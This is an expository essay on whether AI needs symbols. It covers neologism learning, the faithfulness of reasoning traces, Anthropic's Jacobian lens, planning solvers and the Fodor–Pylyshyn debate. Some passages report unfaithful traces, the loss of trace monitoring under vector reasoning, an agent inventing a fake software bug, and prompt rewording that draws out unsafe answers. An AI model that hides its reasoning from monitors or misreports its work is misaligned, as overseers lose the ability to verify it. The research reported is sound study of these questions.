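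### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues want a vocabulary for machine concepts, similar to the words chess players use to discuss each other's games, such as "fork" and "pin". They argue that a new word also guards against wishful thinking. For example, researchers once found a unit in a neural network that tracked the sentiment of reviews fairly well, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate name, such as *sentiment*ₘ, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified yet.

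Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers write prompts that contain the new word and pair each prompt with one answer that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the fitting answers more likely by adjusting only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

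Most of their experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. In one, the new word stood for variety, and Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten guesses 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even after 100 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, it varied its guesses and did much better.

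In another experiment, researchers tried to learn a concept from Gemma. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a new word, *good*ₘ, on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for an "extremely *good*ₘ" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused when they asked for an "extremely not *good*ₘ" one. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word revealed something true about its standards. The effect was modest, with "extremely *good*ₘ" answers averaging 3.8 and "extremely not *good*ₘ" answers averaging 3.2.

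In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word for each of seven simple concepts, then asked the model, Gemma, what each word meant. The training had included no descriptions of the words. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it changed Gemma's answers in the same way.

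The table gives the results as a percentage of the distance from Gemma's normal answers to the training examples. For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
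| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Hewitt and colleagues answered the objection that existing words are enough by arguing that long descriptions are too cumbersome for regular use. In these results, descriptions in ordinary English worked almost as well as the new words on average. The exception was the frequent use of "like", where Gemma followed the new word closely but the English description captured less than a third of the effect. The results support the objection for simple concepts, but all seven concepts already had English names, so the comparison provides little evidence about concepts without them.

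Another objection is that researchers should aim for a complete map of a network's mechanisms instead of new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such a map would be hard to produce for large models and might not bring understanding. For example, biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still can't meaningfully explain its behaviour from the map alone.

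Training a special word for a concept may matter less as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, could follow a concept quite well from ten examples in the prompt. So far, the model trained on the new words can read them but can't produce them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both neologism papers, adds that researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

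The descriptions can also mislead people. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Hewitt and colleagues took this for an error until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", which cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another of Google's models, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models consistently treat "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning English speakers wouldn't expect.

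## Whether fluent language already provides the shared language

When Kambhampati and colleagues argued for a symbolic interface in 2021, few learned systems could hold a conversation. Language models now take instructions and answer questions about their own output in ordinary English, whose words are symbols that people already understand. Someone could therefore accept the argument but object that a chat window already provides such an interface.

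This objection succeeds only if people understand the words, the words accurately describe what the system did and why, and instructions given in those words reliably change its behaviour. Language models easily meet the first requirement, but that doesn't show that they meet the other two.

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that is easy to understand but hard to verify. David tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has a small budget and is travelling with a child. When he asks why it recommended a certain destination for a weekend trip, it answers that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because of the child and his liking for outdoor activities. David understands the answer, but he can't tell whether those factors led to the recommendation or whether the assistant put together a plausible reason afterwards from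 what he had told it. He could start a new conversation without mentioning the child and see whether the recommendation changes, but few people would go to that trouble.

Instructions raise a similar doubt, because nothing in a language model's network guarantees that it will follow them. An instruction is more text in the input, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. A planner, by contrast, can't produce a plan that breaks a precondition in its model of the task.

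### Reasoning traces

Many language models now write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. The trace seems to be a better source of reasons than an explanation requested afterward, because the model computes the answer partly from the trace.

The way models learn to write traces gives some reason for doubt. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use DeepSeek's R1 model as their example in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* During training, R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each problem, and a program checked the answer. Training then made texts that ended in correct answers more likely. A trace with a mistake earned the same reward as a sound one if both ended in the correct answer.

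This training didn't make the traces easy to read either. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek trained the released model further on readable English ones. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this extra training lowered the model's accuracy, and nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users their models' raw traces. At best, users see a summary, which may misdescribe the trace.

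Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chen and others at a major AI company, which found that models' answers are not always faithful to their traces. For example, a hint in the question might determine the answer without appearing in the trace. It is hard to measure how often traces go wrong because there is no agreed standard for correct reasoning in ordinary language. Researchers have to grade the traces by hand or with another language model, and both methods leave room for interpretation.

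### Training on traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from Kambhampati's group, avoided this problem by using traces that a program can check line by line. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cell first. It ranks each cell by

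*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls.

Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so *f* = 1 + 2 = 3. A\* writes "create 1 4 c1 c2" when it adds this cell to its list of cells to explore, and "close 1 4 c1 c2" when it explores the cell. A checking program can repeat these operations and reject the trace if any line refers to a wall, skips to a distant cell or breaks another rule of the algorithm.

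The researchers trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* trace and a correct path. They trained other networks on the same mazes and paths but gave each maze the trace from a different maze. These swapped traces looked normal but were unrelated to the problem.

| Mazes used in training and testing | Traces in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
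| Without loops | none | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| With randomly placed walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With randomly placed walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

A network trained on swapped traces writes a trace that looks like the record of a search, then gives a correct path that the search could not have found. Anyone who read the trace as an explanation would be misled every time. Yet writing traces helps a great deal, since networks trained without them solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes. It is unclear why traces help. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces made the network less accurate, and swapping all of them restored its accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct.

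The researchers then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths whether or not the traces were valid. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the network that had learned from correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, validity stayed at 97–98%. Rewarding only the answer can therefore weaken the connection between trace and answer, but doesn't always.

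Valmeekam and colleagues describe a pronounced lack of correlation between valid traces and correct answers, which overstates some of their results. When a network trained on correct traces solved a familiar kind of maze without loops, its trace was nearly always valid. Validity fell on harder problems. In a separate experiment, 87.9% of traces as long as those in training were valid, compared with 51.8% of the longest ones, at 4,000–4,500 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). But a single bad line makes a trace invalid. If each line takes five tokens and errors are independent, these figures correspond to roughly one bad line in 3,500 and one in 1,300, so almost every line was right even in the longest traces.

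They also tested whether longer traces indicate harder problems, as people often assume. On mazes like those in training, the network's traces were longer when A\* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with randomly placed walls, which were new to this network, the correlation was only 0.02. However, the network solved none of those mazes, so the second correlation describes only failed attempts.

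The swapped traces are the most important result because they show that a trace can improve a model's answers without being about the problem. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the trace describes how the model found its answer. The result doesn't show that every trace is like this. The experiments used small networks that had never learned English, although the researchers report largely consistent results from Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pretrained language model.

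### Whether to read traces as explanations

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should not read traces as explanations or use them to decide whether to trust an answer. They say that if trust matters, someone should check the answer itself. They accept that some parts of a trace may correspond to real reasoning, but say this may be accidental and users can't rely on it.

They support this advice with two user studies by their own group. In one, models trained on R1's long traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces lowest for interpretability, faithfulness and predictability. In the other, people saw answers that they couldn't check. Those who also saw a trace, or a summary of one, trusted the answers more whether or not they were correct, and so accepted more wrong answers. The second study is more worrying for a symbolic interface, because familiar words made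 people more confident without helping them tell which answers were correct.

One reply is that traces have uses besides explaining answers. Kambhampati and colleagues mention researchers who have publicly urged developers to keep traces readable so that people can monitor models. A trace that reveals a problem only some of the time could still be worth reading, because any sign of trouble would be a reason to investigate. However, the absence of such signs would not be a reason to trust the model.

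DeepSeek highlighted a trace in which its model R1 wrote "aha", as if it had had a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that such models have no internal state that could change in this way, and that writing "aha" only adds one token to the text from which the model computes its next step. The text does determine everything the network computes, but the network could still work something out in its middle layers before writing about it, and "aha" could reflect that result. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

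### Words inside the network

Some of the best evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for internal states that correspond to words a model could say, whether or not it is about to say them.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that each layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, *W*, turns the list into a score for every token. The researchers wanted a similar reading from the middle layers. They calculated how a small change to the list at a given layer would change the final list at the same position and later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This produces a table *J* for each layer. If *h* is the list of numbers at that layer, the scores are

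scores = *W* · norm(*J h*),

where "norm" rescales the numbers in the way the model itself does. The averaging picks out states that tend to lead to a word across many contexts, not only in the text at hand. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for tables like *J*.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the internal state for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

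The lens also detected plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and replacing it with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". So the network had selected its rhyme several words before writing it. This shows that a model's words can reflect something it computed earlier, but not that R1 had an insight when it wrote "aha".

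A symbol should also keep its meaning when people reuse it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same replacement in a model's internal states across different questions. For example, they replaced France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers followed the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The replacements worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. So these internal states behave like reusable signs in many cases, but far from all.

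The states that the lens can be used to name account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on its answers. In a test on 90 prompts, the researchers split the internal representation of an unspoken concept into the nameable part and the remainder. Replacing the nameable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they replaced the remainder while holding the nameable part fixed, the figure fell to 6%. The lens is designed to find states that lead to words, so some connection with speech was guaranteed. But those states might not have carried unspoken steps of reasoning too, so the result is evidence of a tie between inner states and words.

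### Where the tie between states and words breaks

Much of what a language model does bypasses these states. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish.

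In another, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and replacing them changed the answer. Suppose someone asks the model why it ended a line where it did, and it answers that the line had reached 46 characters. That answer could be correct but still not faithful, because the model would have put the number into words only when asked, and its original decision didn't depend on the number in that form.

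Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest nameable concepts at each position, across many layers. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell to almost zero on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, but hardly changed on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. On school math problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

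This is probably the strongest reply to the maze experiments, because it suggests that a large language model's answer depends on information in its written steps. But it doesn't show that each step is accurate, and some of the benefit might come from the extra computation that any additional text allows. A more direct test would be to change a number in the written steps and check whether the answer changes to match.

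The lens is also far from a symbolic interface. It returns a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't recover how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be on the list, but the list doesn't show that spiders have eight legs. For the same reason, it can't express that *move-left* requires *skull-not-on-left*.

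Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models, so independent replication would be valuable. The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's researchers. The paper changed partly in response to their questions, so their involvement is closer to peer review than to replication. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

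### Instructions and training in words

Instructions affect these internal states, but imperfectly. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. When models were told to ignore a concept, it appeared less often than when they were told to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. It appeared more often after "don't think about" than after "ignore". These results concern the models' internal states, not whether the models obey, but they show that an instruction's effect can depend on its wording.

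Words had a larger effect through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask about them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug after failing to find a real one. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the internal states for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22.

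This resembles the suggestion by Kambhampati and colleagues that the way a system presents itself in symbols might eventually change how it thinks. Here, training a model to say certain things also changed what it did when it wasn't saying them. The evidence comes from one small model and a test of only 27 cases, graded by another language model. The change also required retraining, so the result doesn't show that a user could get the same effect by typing an instruction.

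### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

A trace is readable only because the model has to choose a token at every step. The model then takes that token's embedding, a vector of numbers, as its next input. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a bandwidth constraint, since one token conveys much less than the internal state that produced it.

A model that reasons in vectors continues from a vector that needn't match any word, without choosing a token. Suppose the vector for "left" is (1, 0), the vector for "right" is (0, 1), and the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. In text, it has to write one of them, such as "left", and continue from (1, 0). In vectors, it could continue from the mixture (0.6, 0.4), which preserves both possibilities. Vectors in real models have thousands of numbers, and the model can learn to use vectors that aren't simple mixtures of those for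 words.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite some evidence that such methods can make answers more accurate, and they see no reason to discourage their use. They think the steps a model produces before its answer are there to help the model, so developers shouldn't have to keep those steps in English for users. This view is consistent with their 2021 argument for a separate interface.

Reasoning in vectors is a serious problem for the objection that fluent language is already the interface. A model that reasons this way may still write fluent answers and explanations, but it leaves no written reasoning to compare them with. A tool like the Jacobian lens might find words related to some of the vectors. However, Gurnee and colleagues used it on models that write their reasoning as text, and a vector such as (0.6, 0.4) has no name in English.

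### A solver that computes and a language model that translates

Language models can also supply the words while another program works out what is true. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built such a system for planning problems where people can't achieve all their goals. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening.

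A formal solver looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them would make a plan possible. Here the only conflict is {*cook*, *match*}. The solver also finds minimal corrections, which are sets of goals that the parent could give up to make the rest possible without giving up more than necessary. These are {*cook*} and {*match*}. If the current plan includes the match, a conversation works as follows:

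1. The parent types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"
2. A language model turns this into a formal question of the type "how", about the goal *cook*.
3. The solver finds that the parent would have to give up {*match*}.
4. A language model writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The solver's answer is true of the planning problem because the solver computes the conflicts from the same formal description that the planner uses. The design can also handle instructions. For example, a language model could translate "never bring kids shopping" into the formula *G*(not *at(kid, store)*). If the translation is right and the user enforces this goal, every plan has to follow the instruction, whereas an instruction in a chat comes with no such guarantee.

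Fouilhé and colleagues consider language models unreliable at planning, so they leave it to a separate program, as do Guan and colleagues, who had GPT-4 draft planning models. Even if a language model planned perfectly, its explanation of why a goal was impossible would still need checking, and the solver's list of conflicts provides a way to check it.

They tested the system on 131 people recruited online, using a harder version of the parent's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a combination with the highest total they could, up to a maximum of 27. Everyone had the same solver, but 66 people used the language model, while the other 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates.

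| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that fluent language led to better plans than fixed phrases did. Participants with the language model did rate the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Those who asked it more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Conversation may have helped the people who used it most, or keener participants may have both asked more and planned better.

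The translation into formal questions worked fairly well. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the language model had interpreted 91 of 100 questions correctly. If errors are independent, someone who asks 11 questions has about a 65% chance of at least one misreading. Some of the nine errors were only unnecessary requests for clarification. In others, the model treated a new question as a follow-up and gave a fluent answer without consulting the solver. As a safeguard, the interface shows its interpretation of a question before giving the solver's answer.

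The study did not test two of the translation steps. The researchers switched off the translation of new goals into formulas so that all participants would have the same task. They also didn't measure whether the language model's answers matched the solver's results, because they considered summaries too difficult to judge. A summary of dozens of conflicts has to leave some out. If it mentions that dinner clashes with the match but not that dinner also clashes with shopping, the parent may cancel the match and still find no time to cook.

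## Whether general intelligence needs symbols inside

The assistant that helps a parent plan an afternoon reasons with symbols, but they are in its solver, and the language model only translates. Whether such a system has symbols "inside" depends on where one draws its boundary. There are at least three places to look:

- the network's weights and activations, which are the numbers it stores and the numbers it computes while running
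- the text a model writes and then reads back, such as a reasoning trace
- the conventional programs around the network, such as a solver

The word "needs" is also ambiguous. General intelligence might need symbols logically, meaning no possible system could lack them. It might need them for efficiency, because a system without them would take far more data or computation. Or it might need them in practice, because engineers can't build it any other way with current methods. A single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute the logical claim, but symbols might still greatly reduce the data or computation such systems require.

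Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the efficiency claim with a system built by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao. A neural network recognises the objects in a picture, and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a network alone can reach 99% accuracy on this task, but needs 700,000 training examples to do so. She says her system needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with 7,000.

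### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, made the best-known claim that intelligence needs symbols in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. In the published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they define a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into structures called expressions. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

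An expression in such a machine designates an object if having the expression lets the machine affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The machine can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the machine can carry out. In a program that plans and plays Montezuma's Revenge, *skull-on-left* designates a state of the game because the program's choices depend on that state, and the program can interpret *move-left* because it designates a process that the program can run.

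Newell and Simon add five conditions. Any symbol can stand for any expression. Every process the machine can perform has an expression that stands for it. The machine can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions last until something changes them, and the machine can hold a practically unlimited number of them. A general-purpose computer comes close to meeting all five conditions.

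Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. By general intelligence they mean the same scope of intelligence as in human action, where behaviour in any real situation can suit one's goals and the circumstances, within some limits of speed and complexity.

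Their case for it has three premises:

1. Symbolic programs already do many tasks that call for intelligence, and the range keeps growing.
2. Models that manipulate symbols explain much of how people solve problems, form concepts and remember.
3. No competing theory specifies a mechanism that could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.
4. Therefore, symbol systems are probably both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence.

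Newell and Simon call the claim that general intelligence needs symbols an empirical generalisation. They compare it to the germ theory of disease and say it could be false, so they are not claiming that intelligence without symbols is logically impossible.

Later developments have weakened the third premise the most. The rivals they considered were behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, which were too vague for anyone to build a working system from. Neural networks are specific enough to build, and they now perform many complex tasks. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns only people. Even if human thought is symbolic, other kinds of intelligence might work differently.

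The hypothesis can be trivially saved by counting every digital computer as a symbol system, since practically every neural network runs on one. *Physical symbol system*, an encyclopedia article, describes a reading on which the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory are symbols. The hypothesis then means only that intelligence can exist in digital form. The article quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who say that on this reading it is a given that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, except to a dualist or "some other sort of mystic".

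For Newell and Simon, a symbol has to designate something. They point out that strings of 0s and 1s in the early theory of computing did not. In their account, designation arrived in 1956 with list processing, a way of programming in which one item in memory can hold the address of another. A single weight in a neural network doesn't obviously designate anything. The text a language model writes to itself fits their definition better, because it lasts, can grow long, and can name a process, such as a program, that the system then runs.

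### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed that the mind is a network of simple units that doesn't operate on structured symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against this proposal in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their main argument starts from the observation that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".

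Learning a language from a phrase book would be different. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn call an ability systematic if, unlike the phrase-book user's, it comes together with closely related abilities. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
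2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. It follows naturally if both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together in different ways.
4. No other explanation is on offer.
5. Therefore, mental representations have parts and a structure, as sentences do.
6. Connectionist networks don't have representations of this kind.
7. Therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

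A simple example shows the appeal of the third premise. With ten people, there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible thoughts about who loves whom, counting self-love. A mind could form all 100 from ten names, the symbol *loves* and a rule for combining them. If it instead stored each thought as an unstructured whole, it would need 100 representations, and any of them could be missing.

Adding more detailed features to a network doesn't solve the problem. One unit might stand for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved. But if these are separate basic units, nothing connects them, and a network could have one without the other.

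Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered an argument from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Connectionists could reply that nobody understands more than a finite number, so Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity, which doesn't require assuming infinite abilities. They believed animals are systematic too. If they weren't, it should be common to find an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but can't learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They offered this as a bet, with no experiment to support it.

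The argument is about human and animal minds, so extending it to AI requires the further premise that any general intelligence would be systematic. That seems reasonable, since a system that understood "the dog chased the child" but not "the child chased the dog" would have a strange gap in its abilities. The fourth premise is more doubtful, because the lack of other explanations in 1988 doesn't mean none exist.

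### Networks that implement symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could be systematic. Connectionists and their critics agreed that one can build any conventional computer from simple units like those in a network. A VAX, a popular computer of the time, is a network of switches that pass signals to one another, yet it works on symbols. If the brain worked the same way, connectionism would describe how the brain implements symbolic thought, much as chemistry describes what rocks are made of, rather than offer a rival theory of thought.

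*Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, presents this as a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one.

A symbolist could defend this dilemma against any successful network by crediting its success to hidden symbols, so "implements" has to mean something researchers can check. For example, the network's state for "John loves the girl" should contain parts that recur in its state for "the girl loves John", and what the network does next should depend on how those parts are combined. A network might meet this standard only roughly, with parts that change somewhat from one thought to the next. The dilemma leaves open whether that counts as implementing symbols or as an alternative to them.

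A network could pass such a test without containing any written rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn require explicit symbols in the data a machine works on, but they allow its rules to be built into its wiring. So failing to find a rule of grammar inside a network would not be evidence against their view.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent advocate of symbolic methods, uses the same distinction in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He separates neural networks that are compatible with symbol manipulation from those meant to replace it. Most research has been on the second kind, which he attributes to the sociology of the field rather than to logical necessity. He therefore objects to one way of using neural networks and has never proposed giving them up.

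### Networks that now pass the old tests

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks have undermined the traditional evidence for symbols in the human mind. That evidence consists of three abilities:

- **Compositionality**, or combining known parts in new ways. Language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, a combination they are unlikely to have met in training.
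- **Productivity**, or producing and understanding new structures. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
- **Fast learning** from a few examples. Large language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt.

Fast learning depends on what a learner expects in advance. Told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is valid too, and another might guess "3, 4 → 3". For a long time, only models with built-in symbols seemed to share people's expectations. Networks can now acquire similar expectations through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning tasks. Each task gives the network a few examples and then tests it on new cases, and training adjusts the network to do better on the tests. If every task is to recognise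 a new kind of object, and shape always determines the answer, the network learns to rely on shape. It can then learn another kind of object from a few pictures.

The reply weakens the inference from systematic behaviour to internal symbols. If a symbolic mind has a 90% chance of behaving systematically and a mind without symbols has only a 10% chance, systematic behaviour favours symbols by nine to one. If a mind without symbols instead has an 80% chance, the ratio falls to nine to eight.

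But this assumes that the networks work without symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn would dispute that, because a network with these abilities may have learned to implement symbols. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility. They think the truth is probably between networks that simply implement traditional symbolic systems and networks that are nothing like them. They conclude that supporters of symbolic thought need new evidence, either from different kinds of behaviour or from inside the networks.

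Changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a prompt can still make a language model give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise withhold, which looks more like memorising phrases than learning general rules. Griffiths and colleagues reply that people are imperfect too. In the 1980s, connectionists used hard-to-follow sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" to argue that people's grasp of grammar is limited. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed such failures on limited memory, since people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the same explanation may account for some of the networks' failures on long inputs. It would be unfair to accept this explanation for people but reject it for networks without checking.

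The difference in data is harder to dismiss. People learn a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large language models learn from trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on a human-sized amount are much less capable. Built-in symbols might help models learn from less data, even if general intelligence doesn't logically require them.

### Marr's levels and the source of the training data

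Griffiths and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right about different levels of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three:

- The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like.
- The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution.
- The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

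At the computational level, the laws of arithmetic make 27 + 15 equal 42. At the algorithmic level, one person might add 7 and 5 and carry the 1, another might add 10 and then 5 to 27, and a neural network might use an entirely different method. At the implementation level, the adder might consist of neurons or transistors.

People may therefore need symbols to describe what a system achieves even if the system does not use symbols to achieve it. Griffiths and colleagues hold that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar belong at the computational level, and that networks increasingly explain how minds approximate them at the algorithmic level. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept this compromise, because their claim was about the representations minds actually use, which belong to the algorithmic level.

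Griffiths and colleagues caution that the networks they discuss all learned from the products of symbolic systems, including human language, computer code and mathematics. Some developers also use symbolic programs to check a model's answers during training. So far, networks trained on child-sized amounts of language or on video from a child's point of view don't have strong symbolic abilities. But these networks also had much less data, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the lack of symbols.

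Given this caveat, language models show at most that a system can get its symbols from outside, without its designers building them in. They can't show that intelligence is possible in a world without symbols. During training, a network might learn to use the symbols it is given much as people do, or it might find other ways to imitate what people produce with them.

### Researchers who want more symbols and researchers who want fewer

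In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They say that networks on their own need too much data, struggle with structured reasoning, do badly in situations unlike their training, and can't easily use what experts already know. Training a network on a rule, such as a limit on how much of a drug to prescribe, also doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it.

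One of their examples is a chatbot asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. A language model alone may get the number wrong, but an extension can translate the question into a lookup in Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation and factual queries, and return the stored answer.

Belle and Marcus conclude, as a claim about practice, that neuro-symbolic methods are likely to be necessary for progress but not sufficient. Their evidence that networks struggle with composite reasoning and planning is dated, since it comes from 2018 and 2022 studies that predate today's reasoning models. Networks' lack of guarantees is a better argument because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Belle and Marcus also object that a purely neural system's predictions are hard to explain, but that supports a symbolic interface rather than internal symbols.

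The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes the opposite view. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that attempts to build human knowledge into AI have repeatedly done worse than methods that use large amounts of data and computing power for search and learning. He told Nature, in the article Scientific American reprinted, that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Sun's claim that richer models need less explicit reasoning lends some support to Sutton's view.

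Sutton objects to handwork, and symbols don't have to be made by hand. Latplan learned its own symbols, so it wouldn't violate his lesson. Newell and Simon thought symbol systems solve problems by search, which is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. They described search as generating and changing symbol structures until one passes a test. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, still searches a symbolic tree of moves and uses a neural network alongside it.

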